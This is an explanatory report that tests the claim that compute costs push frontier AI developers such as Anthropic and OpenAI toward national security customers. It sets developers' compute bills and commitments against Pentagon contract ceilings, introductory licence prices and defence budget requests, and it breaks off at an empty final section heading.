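# Do compute costs push frontier AI developers toward national security customers, and what changes when they do?

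## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Others include Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They all need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train models and run them for customers. Compute is expensive, and the developers have promised to pay for a great deal of it years ahead. Over the same period, they have become more open to working with the armed forces. According to the magazine Public Seminar (2026), OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google have all changed company policy since early 2024 to make cooperation with the US military normal.

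Some observers think the cost of AI explains why developers have become more willing to do defence work. Hays (2024) gave an early form of the argument in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, writing that generative AI already cost hundreds of billions of dollars to build and run, that companies felt pressure to show returns, and that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War) had a budget of almost a trillion dollars. The blogger Dubach goes further in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, expecting AI companies' ethical objections to weaken as the defence money grows. Together, these arguments make a causal claim with several steps, and judging it takes some background on how developers spend and how governments buy.

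### Why a model costs money before it earns any

Training a model is a fixed cost, since the bill is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Answering questions is a variable cost, which rises with use because every answer takes some chip time. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper on when firms should automate work, makes the same distinction. It adds that the two costs are linked, because a more accurate model takes more compute to train and, being larger, costs more each time somebody uses it.

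Fixed compute costs currently far exceed the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to its share prospectus, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's finances, found that the Chinese developer Z.ai spent about twenty dollars on research compute for every dollar it spent on running models in the first half of 2025.

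A developer pays the fixed cost of research again for each new model, and new models come quickly. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research in the four months before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. During the four months in which GPT-5 was its leading model, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the compute to serve users, leaving about $2 billion to cover the research. Then GPT-5.2 replaced it. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho acknowledge that research can't be cleanly assigned to individual models, and some of that $5 billion will have helped later ones. Even so, the developer pays for the research first and has a few months to earn the money back before a rival or its own next model takes over.

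Data centres have to be built and paid for before any of this can happen, so developers sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future computing capacity, often whether or not they use it. By October 2026 Anthropic had signed at least $475 billion of these with its cloud suppliers, and it owes much of that sum regardless of demand. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice.

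Capital intensity is how much a firm must invest or commit in advance for each dollar it earns. A one-gigawatt data centre is a clear example of high capital intensity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its cost at $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Developers rent most of their capacity, so the cloud company usually pays the $38 billion, but the developer's long commitment shifts much of the risk of unused capacity to the developer. Training costs are also rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

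### Who the national security customers are, and how they buy

A national security customer is a defence ministry, armed service or intelligence agency, or a contractor buying for one. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the ways AI companies can make money into four markets: businesses, consumers, governments and the company's own internal use of its models. National security customers are part of the government market.

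National security customers can use much the same product as everyone else because AI is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. A model that sorts a law firm's documents can also sort captured ones. A dual-use industry sells to both kinds of buyer, as chipmakers have done for decades. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) calls the term ill-defined and prefers to think of a spectrum. Ordinary cloud services that also carry military systems are near one end and targeting software for drones is near the other, though Bego adds that even this software might help an oil company watch a remote installation. When Hays was reporting in late 2024, most military work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests, much of it routine office work such as labelling and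 sorting data.

Selling to a defence ministry is harder than selling to a bank. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) attributes this to procurement law and practice, which deter firms that could do comparable commercial work with less cost, delay and risk. One way around this in the United States is the prototype agreement, which is exempt from most standard procurement rules. The company builds something for the Pentagon to try, and may get larger orders if the trial succeeds.

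Other purchases run through contracts that set a period and a maximum value, called the contract ceiling, and leave the actual orders for later. The government commits (or "obligates") money order by order and pays it out later still, so the ceiling, the obligated sum and the money spent can differ greatly. Headlines tend to use the ceiling. For example, Dubach writes that Palantir's contract for Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse battlefield data, went from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion, and both figures are ceilings.

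Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so a developer cannot serve them from its ordinary data centres. It needs a copy of the model inside the secure system, official approval for that system, and staff with security clearances, which Dubach says take 243 days on average to process. Few developers could do all this alone at first, and many sales go through a company that already has access. Microsoft won approval for Pentagon agencies to use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, after what Hays describes as years of investment in special infrastructure. Amazon, a large backer of Anthropic, is also among the Pentagon's biggest cloud suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company that Dubach says took more than half of its 2025 revenue from governments, builds developers' models into its own software. A unit that gets a model this way pays the reseller, so a developer's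 own contracts with the Pentagon show only part of its defence business.

### The claim as a chain

The claim has four links, and the full version needs all of them.

For the claim to hold, frontier AI must have high fixed costs that fall due before the revenue to cover them is certain. Developers must also be unable to easily reduce their commitments when sales disappoint.

Next, the costs must make the developer need something it cannot readily get elsewhere. This may be money or something the state controls, such as permission to build data centres or sell abroad. High costs alone do not create such a need. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but any paying customer could meet that need.

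A LessWrong post, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, goes further and attributes the shortage to growth. Suppose a developer keeps half of each dollar of sales after paying for the compute that served the customer. If it uses half its compute to serve customers, what it keeps pays for the other half, which it uses for research, and it breaks even. Now suppose it wants three times as much compute next year, and wants to use as much for research this year as it will use to serve customers next year. If it has one unit of compute this year, it needs 1.5 units for research alone, which is half of next year's three. It has to rent the extra compute on worse terms, and someone has to fund that. If this is right, the developer is short of money because it is growing so fast, and the shortage would ease if growth slowed. Whether it could slow down without losing out to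 rivals that did not is a separate and probably harder question.

For the claim to hold, the need for money must also send the developer to national security customers in particular. It could instead look for more business customers, sell advertising, raise money from investors or grow more slowly. Defence must offer some advantage over these options, and the one usually suggested is duration. An investor told Hays that defence money can come in for years. At the extreme, the buyer becomes an anchor customer, whose guaranteed purchases let a supplier finance capacity that it then also sells to others, much as an airline that orders the first fifty aircraft makes the production line possible. However, the difficulty of selling through defence procurement makes these customers less attractive.

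Factors other than compute costs could also explain the turn to defence. Hays mentions that military work had become more respectable in technology circles, and that lay-offs had quietened the employees who used to protest against it. Bego sees an ideological side to the American case as well as a commercial one, with companies presenting themselves as defenders of US power. If factors like these explain the turn, compute costs and defence contracts rose together without the first causing the second.

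Last, the new customer must change how the developer behaves. The developer may alter its safety work, including the limits it sets on refusals (cases where a model declines a request). It may also publish less, or become slower at incident disclosure, which means telling regulators, customers or the public about a harmful or dangerous failure or misuse of an AI system. The customer can influence the developer most directly through the contract. An "all lawful purposes" term lets the government use the model for anything the law allows and prevents the developer from adding its own limits.

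People disagree even about whether defence work makes AI developers more or less careful about safety. Bego worries that a government and an industry that rely on each other will both feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush deployment. CNAS expects governments, like businesses, to be more cautious buyers than consumers are, so defence work could raise the demand for safety. That seems less likely to hold for the current Pentagon, which has sharply cut its own testing of major weapons systems and its assessment of risks to civilians, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York.

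Dubach offers OpenAI's retreat from open publication as a sign of the pull of defence work. By Dubach's dates, however, OpenAI withheld part of GPT-2 in 2019 and kept GPT-4's design secret in 2023, before the industry's policy changes of 2024, and ordinary commercial rivalry could account for both decisions. Defence customers can also change how a developer behaves even if the earlier links in the claim fail. A developer that took up defence work out of patriotism would face the same contract terms as one that did it for the money.

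### Three versions, and what would count against each

"Need" can mean several things, and arguments for the claim often don't distinguish them. A commentary from the Christensen Institute, a think tank on innovation, explains OpenAI's Pentagon contract by saying that investors who have put a trillion dollars into computing infrastructure cannot risk seeing the company blacklisted, and that OpenAI cannot pass up a foothold in a market where Anthropic leads. The first reason concerns a threat the state can make and the second concerns hoped-for sales, so they would leave different evidence.

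The revenue version of the claim is that developers turn to national security customers because they need the money. In Dubach's strong form of this argument, the companies burn billions of dollars a year, and government contracts offer predictable, politically protected income that does not vanish when a competitor releases a better model. Defence income is tiny compared with the developers' bills today, but this does not refute the claim, because a company may sign now for income it expects later. The claim can't be tested without a deadline for that later income, and a fair deadline would be the end of the developers' compute commitments. If their own forecasts and the Pentagon's budgets show defence income staying marginal until then, that would be strong evidence against the revenue version. It would also count against this version if Google, which can pay for compute out of advertising,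 turned to defence as early and on the same terms as developers that live on investors' money.

In the goodwill version of the claim, developers need the state's favour, and the contract matters mainly for the standing it brings. CNAS's proposals give an idea of how much the state can grant or withhold. It proposes that Washington attach safety and security conditions to its approvals for AI infrastructure, and make access to American technology abroad depend on US security interests. Bego adds that governments may come under pressure to bail out companies they regard as vital to national security.

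Losing the government's goodwill can also be costly. After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, the Pentagon issued a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which bars it from some government work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The more a developer has committed to spend on compute, the more it is hurt by losing a permit or sales. The goodwill version of the claim would be weaker if developers that refuse the government kept getting the same permits, chips and commercial customers as those that comply. If developers with modest compute commitments were just as deferential as those with enormous ones, goodwill might still matter, but compute costs would not be the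 reason.

In the state-pull version, the government draws developers in regardless of their finances. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanding unrestricted access to the companies' models and using aggressive tactics to get it. If such pressure fully explains why developers take on national security work, compute costs play no part, since a developer with no debts would have faced the same pressure.

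The state-pull version does not easily explain the timing. Bego traces Washington's repeated appeals to Silicon Valley back to the 2010s, well before today's compute bills, and a steady pull cannot explain why company policies changed in 2024. Either the pull grew stronger or the companies' resistance weakened, and money is one possible reason for weaker resistance. Evidence that developers sought defence work before officials pressed them, or that the government leaves alone companies that decline, would count against this version. The most informative finding would be that pressure worked on developers short of money but failed on those with plenty, because it would mean that the state applies the pressure and finances determine which developers give in.

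## How large are the compute bills, and do ordinary customers cover them?

More is public about Anthropic's finances than about those of most other frontier developers, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and US law required it to publish its accounts in a prospectus first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, gave results to the end of June, and an amendment a week later added July to September. Comparisons with OpenAI and xAI are rougher because OpenAI has not yet listed its shares and xAI is now part of SpaceX.

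### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About 80% came from business customers who pay by use. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, which left a margin of about 85% before research, staff and marketing costs. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* refers to this margin in its title.

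Press reports disagree about how much of the research bill is compute. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the half-year, so Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research compute must be too high. It is most likely the whole research budget, including researchers' pay. If the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers was all compute, about $6.5 billion of compute was left for research and other uses, so research probably took more than twice as much compute as paying customers did.

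The other large costs Franzen reports were $3.15 billion for staff and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Total operating costs were about $17 billion, and the operating loss was $693 million. Customers therefore covered about 96 cents of every dollar Anthropic spent, including on research.

The much larger losses in the headlines come mostly from an accounting rule. Anthropic borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company's value rises, so does the value of the shares it owes its lenders, and it must record that increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. This charge made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss for the nine months to September, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Over the first half of the year, the business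 brought in $3.93 billion more cash than it paid out, though Anthropic attributes part of that to the timing of customers' and suppliers' payments.

### Two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute?

Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the claim fits only the second quarter, when Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio was only about 1.4 in the first quarter. For the first half as a whole, Franzen's total for compute gives about $1.82 of revenue per dollar, and the sum of Kahn's two cost figures gives $1.35.

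The ratio includes all compute, for training as well as for serving customers, but leaves out staff, marketing and every other cost, so a developer can have a ratio well above one and still lose money. With a ratio of 2.08, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter the ratio fell to 1.72, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion.

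Two costs explain most of that loss, according to the amended prospectus quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. One was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. It used no cash in the quarter, and without it Anthropic would have made a profit. The other was $5.0 billion for compute rented at short notice, which was much more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts and made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. This fits the argument in the LessWrong post on AI companies' profitability that a fast-growing developer has to rent extra compute on worse terms.

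Prices also fell. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew 47% in those three months, down from 144% in the previous three.

The developers changed their policies on military work before any of these healthy ratios existed. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, and in the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar it earned, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter post *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents. When a developer decided in 2024 whether to take on defence work, its revenue from customers fell far short of its compute costs. The 2026 figures are a better guide to whether it needs defence money now than to the pressure it felt then.

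### Bills that arrive whether or not customers do

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $475 billion to about $1 trillion, mostly because people count different things on different dates. Kahn's $475 billion covers only cloud contracts, and adding chip leases raises his total to as much as $750 billion. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that value, or $441 billion. A week after the first prospectus, the company disclosed a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

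Anthropic has promised to spend about $13 for every dollar of revenue it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace, an unusually high ratio. The payments run to 2045, so their schedule matters more than the total. According to Sacra's breakdown, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion in revenue in a year, slightly less than its commitments for the next twelve months, which don't include salaries. From late 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average roughly $116 billion a year. Anthropic needs about 70% more revenue than it has now to meet them, and more again to cover its other costs. Growth in the third quarter alone added about $22 billion to its yearly pace, a little under half of the increase it needs to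 meet the payments, so it could get there quite soon if customers keep increasing their use. It doesn't have long, because the higher payments start in late 2027.

The danger is that many customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, while Anthropic pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it uses less, a mismatch Kahn points out. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) takes its title from the prospectus's wording of this obligation.

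If customers had used a fifth less of Anthropic's services in the third quarter, revenue would have been about $3.4 billion lower. The long-term contracts would have cost the same, so Anthropic could have saved money only on whatever short-term compute it could drop in time. If it had dropped none, its operating loss for the quarter would have been close to $4 billion. Expensive short-term rental therefore gives a developer some protection, because it is the part of the bill that the developer can cut. Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity, which will lower its costs while demand holds up but leave it less able to cut spending if demand falls.

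Anthropic has warned, Franzen reports, that failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements and cut off its access to essential resources.

Few customers have made commitments that would offset Anthropic's compute payments. Contracted revenue that the company had not yet earned ("remaining performance obligations") stood at $10.8 billion in June and $13.8 billion in September. That is about a fifth of the compute payments due in the next year. Anthropic is trying to raise the figure by offering lower rates to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. Long-term commitments could therefore come from ordinary companies as well as defence ministries.

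Anthropic also depends on a few large customers, with the top five bringing in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Fully enforcing its rules could therefore have cost it around $2 billion over those nine months, so a developer with large fixed bills has a reason to be lenient with paying customers, whether or not a government is involved.

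In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) is much more optimistic about the same prospectus, arguing that Anthropic is profitable and has spent little of its investors' money, since it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Both readings can be right, because Mowshowitz describes the bills Anthropic has already paid and Kahn describes those still to come. Including an unused credit line, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of commitments at next year's rate even with no revenue. Anthropic therefore has serious long-term exposure but no immediate need for any particular customer.

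### OpenAI, SpaceX and Google

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, so revenue covered 38 cents of each dollar of cost. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with compute and also owns part of it. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Revenue therefore covered about 48 cents of each dollar of cost, up from 38 cents in 2025. The comparison makes 2026 look somewhat better than it was, though, because "adjusted" losses usually leave out the shares a company gives its staff.

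Part of the difference from Anthropic is probably the kind of customer. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing but still use chip time with every question. OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to users of its free and cheapest versions to earn some revenue from them.

OpenAI's commitments to suppliers are also large. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. This figure is less firm than those in Anthropic's prospectus because it comes from a social media post, and OpenAI's plans may have changed in the year since.

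SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, can use income from rockets and satellite internet to help cover the cost of AI. It also rents out compute. According to anintent, a blog relaying a CNBC report, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) until May 2029 to use its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. The parent company of one developer has thus found a buyer for data-centre capacity in a direct competitor, without turning to the state. As long as compute is scarce, a company with more than it needs can rent it to a rival. If the whole industry had too much at once, rivals would not need to rent it, and a buyer whose demand did not follow the AI market would become more valuable.

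Google needs outside money least. It trains and runs its models largely on chips it designed, in its own data centres, and can put the models into products that already have customers, such as Search and Android. Its parent, Alphabet, reported net income of about $132 billion for 2025, most of it from businesses that existed long before generative AI. Google also profits from its rivals' need for compute. Anthropic, which it partly owns, has made a long-term commitment to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud.

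### Who pays the difference

Investors buying shares have filled most of the gap so far. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May. In November its public offering sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Some of that may have gone to earlier shareholders, whom the prospectus also allowed to sell. Still, the sale raised more than a year's worth of compute commitments for roughly a twentieth of the company, which no customer could easily match. Investors pay such prices because they expect enormous future sales, so the money gives a developer time to find customers but does not remove the need for them.

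Governments are already among these investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, were among the leaders of Anthropic's February round. The Qatar Investment Authority had invested the previous September. Buying shares lets the Gulf states in particular put money into frontier AI without buying much of it for their armed forces.

Ordinary loans play a smaller part than the size of the compute bills might suggest. Anthropic's unused credit line is $14.8 billion. Leases provide much of the financing that loans would in other industries. Parekh puts Anthropic's five-year leases on Google-designed chips, which it gets through the chip company Broadcom, at about $161 billion. Under a lease, the developer uses the chips now and owes a fixed sum later. Tully notes that Anthropic is also starting to buy chips itself and equip data centres that others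 operate. Its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, so this would be a large change, and it would increase the money the company needs before any revenue arrives.

Suppliers also finance developers by investing in them. When a cloud company buys shares in a developer and the developer spends the money on that company's cloud, the investment comes back as sales. CNAS warns that such circular deals could concentrate the AI market further. The deals are convenient for developers, and a supplier that owns shares has a reason to be lenient if a developer struggles to pay, since it would lose on its shares as well as its contract. However, the deals do not show that anyone else wants the product.

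While these funding sources stay open, a developer that is short of money can raise far more from investors and suppliers than from military contracts. This weakens the claim that developers turn to the military for revenue. The claim would be stronger if share prices fell sharply while developers' commitments kept coming due. OpenAI, which spends about two dollars for each one it earns, would then come under pressure before Anthropic did.

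The table below compares income with operating costs, which include research and staff. Income includes the developers' small sales to governments. Google and SpaceX have other businesses that can fund their AI spending, so a ratio for the whole company would be a poor measure of their AI finances.

| Developer | Period | Income | Operating costs | Income per dollar of cost | What covers the rest |
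|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.96 | Share sales and convertible notes |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $0.97 | As above |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | $0.38 | Investors, including Microsoft |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026, adjusted | About $10 billion | About $21 billion | About $0.48 | As above |
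| SpaceX (includes xAI) | 2026 | AI income sits within a larger group | AI costs sit within a larger group | – | Rockets, satellite internet, and about $15 billion a year in rent from Anthropic |
| Google | 2025 | AI income sits within a larger group | AI costs sit within a larger group | – | Alphabet's profits, about $132 billion in 2025 |

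## How much do national security customers pay?

The developers' best-known sales to governments are four agreements with the Pentagon, which signed with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI that July. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million. The total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon took up every option in all four, which it had not promised to do (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025).

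Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself. The Pentagon did not say which missions the software would serve. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon's AI chief, Doug Matty, spoke of using commercial products in warfighting, intelligence and business systems, which covers most of what the Pentagon does.

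The agreements also guaranteed little work. The four companies have to compete with one another for individual orders (Washington Technology, *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, 2025), so a company could hold a $200 million agreement and earn very little from it.

### What the government has committed

According to the Pentagon's June 2025 contract notice, OpenAI's agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon obligated only $1,999,998, or 1% of that, at signing. Later orders may have added to the obligated sum.

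Across the government, there is a wide gap between what contracts could be worth and what agencies have committed to spend. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts, dating from September 2023 to March 2026, whose descriptions mention AI. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, but agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion, about 8% of that. The Pentagon held 98.9% of the potential value. Searching descriptions for "AI" is a crude method, because it misses a cloud contract through which an office buys a chatbot and counts the whole of a large contract in which AI plays a small part. Still, the ratio is a rough guide. At 8%, the obligated part of a $200 million Pentagon agreement would be about $16 million, which Anthropic earned every four or five hours in the first half of 2026.

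The $7.2 billion covers every supplier, from consultancies to small software firms, over two and a half years. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was about $10 billion.

### Setting $200 million against Anthropic's accounts

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic could bring in at most $200 million. The table compares Anthropic's finances in 2026 with what the company would have received if the Pentagon had paid the full amount, spread evenly over two years.

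| Measure of Anthropic's finances | Size | How the agreement compares |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, at the pace of the first half of 2026 | $32.6 billion a year | 0.3%, at $100 million a year |
| Revenue, at the pace of the third quarter | $68 billion a year | 0.15%, at $100 million a year |
| Commitments to cloud suppliers | $475 billion | 0.04% |
| All purchase commitments and leases | $895.4 billion | 0.02% |
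| Research budget, first half of 2026 | $9.7 billion | Under four days' spending |
| Compute for research and other internal uses, first half of 2026 (estimate) | $6.5 billion | Under six days' spending |

The agreement was larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year was $1.16 billion, so $100 million a year would have been about 4% of its revenue at that rate. It would have been about a quarter of Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million. OpenAI was already larger, with annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025 according to Breaking Defense, so the same sum was about 1% of its revenue. A young company that expected the Pentagon to spend up to the ceiling and then place bigger orders could reasonably have seen Anthropic's agreement as a meaningful source of income, though commercial sales later grew so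 fast that it no longer was.

### Licences that cost less than a dollar

Some of the developers' other sales to the government bring in almost nothing. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced introductory offers from four developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each asked for one dollar, Google asked for 47 cents per agency, and xAI asked for 42 cents per agency for eighteen months' use of its Grok models. If all 441 federal agencies counted by Denford and colleagues accepted xAI's offer, the company would collect about $185.

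A licence at that price loses money as soon as people use it, so the developers must want something other than the fee, such as customers who get used to the product or pay to renew later.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gives staff access to commercial models on its unclassified network. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for about three million people, including soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. If the Pentagon paid $20 a month per person, roughly the price of an individual chatbot subscription, it would spend $720 million a year. If one developer won all of that, it would add about 1% to revenue the size of Anthropic's. Agents use far more compute than chatbots do, so a military that used them heavily could spend several times as much, but it would still be a modest customer compared with the businesses that provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

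Classified work is harder to price. In February 2026 xAI and OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks, and other firms followed. Public argument has centred on the limits in these agreements, and OpenAI announced its own without giving a value. Intelligence agencies reveal even less. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had by then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the White House chief of staff had authorised the agency to keep using one of the company's models. Public records leave out contracts like this one, so AI developers earn more from defence and intelligence work than the published agreements suggest. But for unpublished contracts to make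 up even 5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, they would have to be worth more than $3 billion a year, a great deal to spend on one supplier's software.

Palantir depends heavily on government customers. It reported revenue of about $4.5 billion for 2025, and Dubach notes that more than half came from governments, so they paid it at least $2.2 billion. That is over twenty times the most that Anthropic could have earned in a year from its Pentagon agreement. Some of the money goes to the developers whose models Palantir builds into its software. If a tenth of it did, they would share about $220 million a year, roughly twice what one of them could earn in a year from its July 2025 agreement. Palantir does not train frontier models, so training costs cannot explain its reliance on governments.

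Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, writes that defence technology companies get less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract spending. That figure, from a 2026 Reagan Foundation report card, measures the share of the Pentagon's money that goes to a group of newer, mostly investor-funded firms. It doesn't show how much of a frontier developer's revenue comes from the Pentagon. The best available figures for that are upper limits worked out from contract ceilings, like the 0.3% in the table.

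Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military and would gain from more funding, as he acknowledges, but his account of where the money comes from is still useful. The Pentagon buys most such software from its operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and flying hours. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $67.1 billion for defence, and according to Lackey none of it was set aside for AI software. A commander who wants a new AI tool may therefore have to give up some training to pay for it.

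### A much larger request, for chips

The Pentagon has asked for far more to buy computing hardware, including $29.5 billion in its fiscal year 2027 budget request for a program called the AI Arsenal. That fiscal year began in October 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a plan to build secure data centres at several sites and fill them with advanced chips and supercomputers, all owned by the government. Until now, the Pentagon has paid for scattered groups of chips.

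The amount is roughly 37 times the combined ceilings of the four 2025 agreements. It would cover about three-quarters of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at $38 billion. That would give the Pentagon a substantial facility, but it would still buy less compute than the largest commercial buyers.

Other sources give different figures for the same effort. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". The news site Defence Blog reports a $4.2 billion budget line for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, which had received no money in either of the two previous years. The smaller sums are probably part of the larger plan, so adding the figures together would count some of the money twice.

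The bigger problem for the plan is how the administration chose to fund it. Of the total defence request of about $1.5 trillion, $1.15 trillion was to go through the normal annual spending bills and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. The AI Arsenal depended on the reconciliation money, which Congress has not provided. According to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026), House Republicans offered only $60 billion for defence in July. The House adopted that plan by a two-vote margin, and the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections.

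The elections made the $350 billion even less likely, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that the reconciliation bill was probably off the table and noted that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion. President Trump and Hegseth kept pressing for the full amount, while Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported that some Pentagon officials were working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. The committee's current chair, the Republican Mike Rogers, said that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

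The Senate's annual defence bill appears to provide less than half of what the Pentagon requested for the AI Arsenal. In November Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the bill. By the figures in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, about $40.6 billion of that appears to be for multi-year munitions contracts, $9.4 billion is for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $5.7 billion is for F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else the senators moved, and the AI Arsenal is very unlikely to get all of it.

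In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators also object to paying for long-term programmes with one-time money, arguing that it weakens the steady signals that persuade companies to invest in new capacity. They add that almost a year after Congress passed the last package of this kind, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the money. This casts doubt on the idea that defence income is attractive because it lasts. A munitions maker can wait for a slow buyer, but money that may arrive late and only once is little help to a developer with large compute payments due every year.

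The intelligence agencies are also trying to buy computing hardware. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a $9 billion request for data centres that can run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. As of May, Congress had not approved the request, but the administration was moving $800 million from other programmes to buy computing capacity sooner. The combined ceilings of the four 2025 agreements are also $800 million.

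### Why capacity matters more than licences

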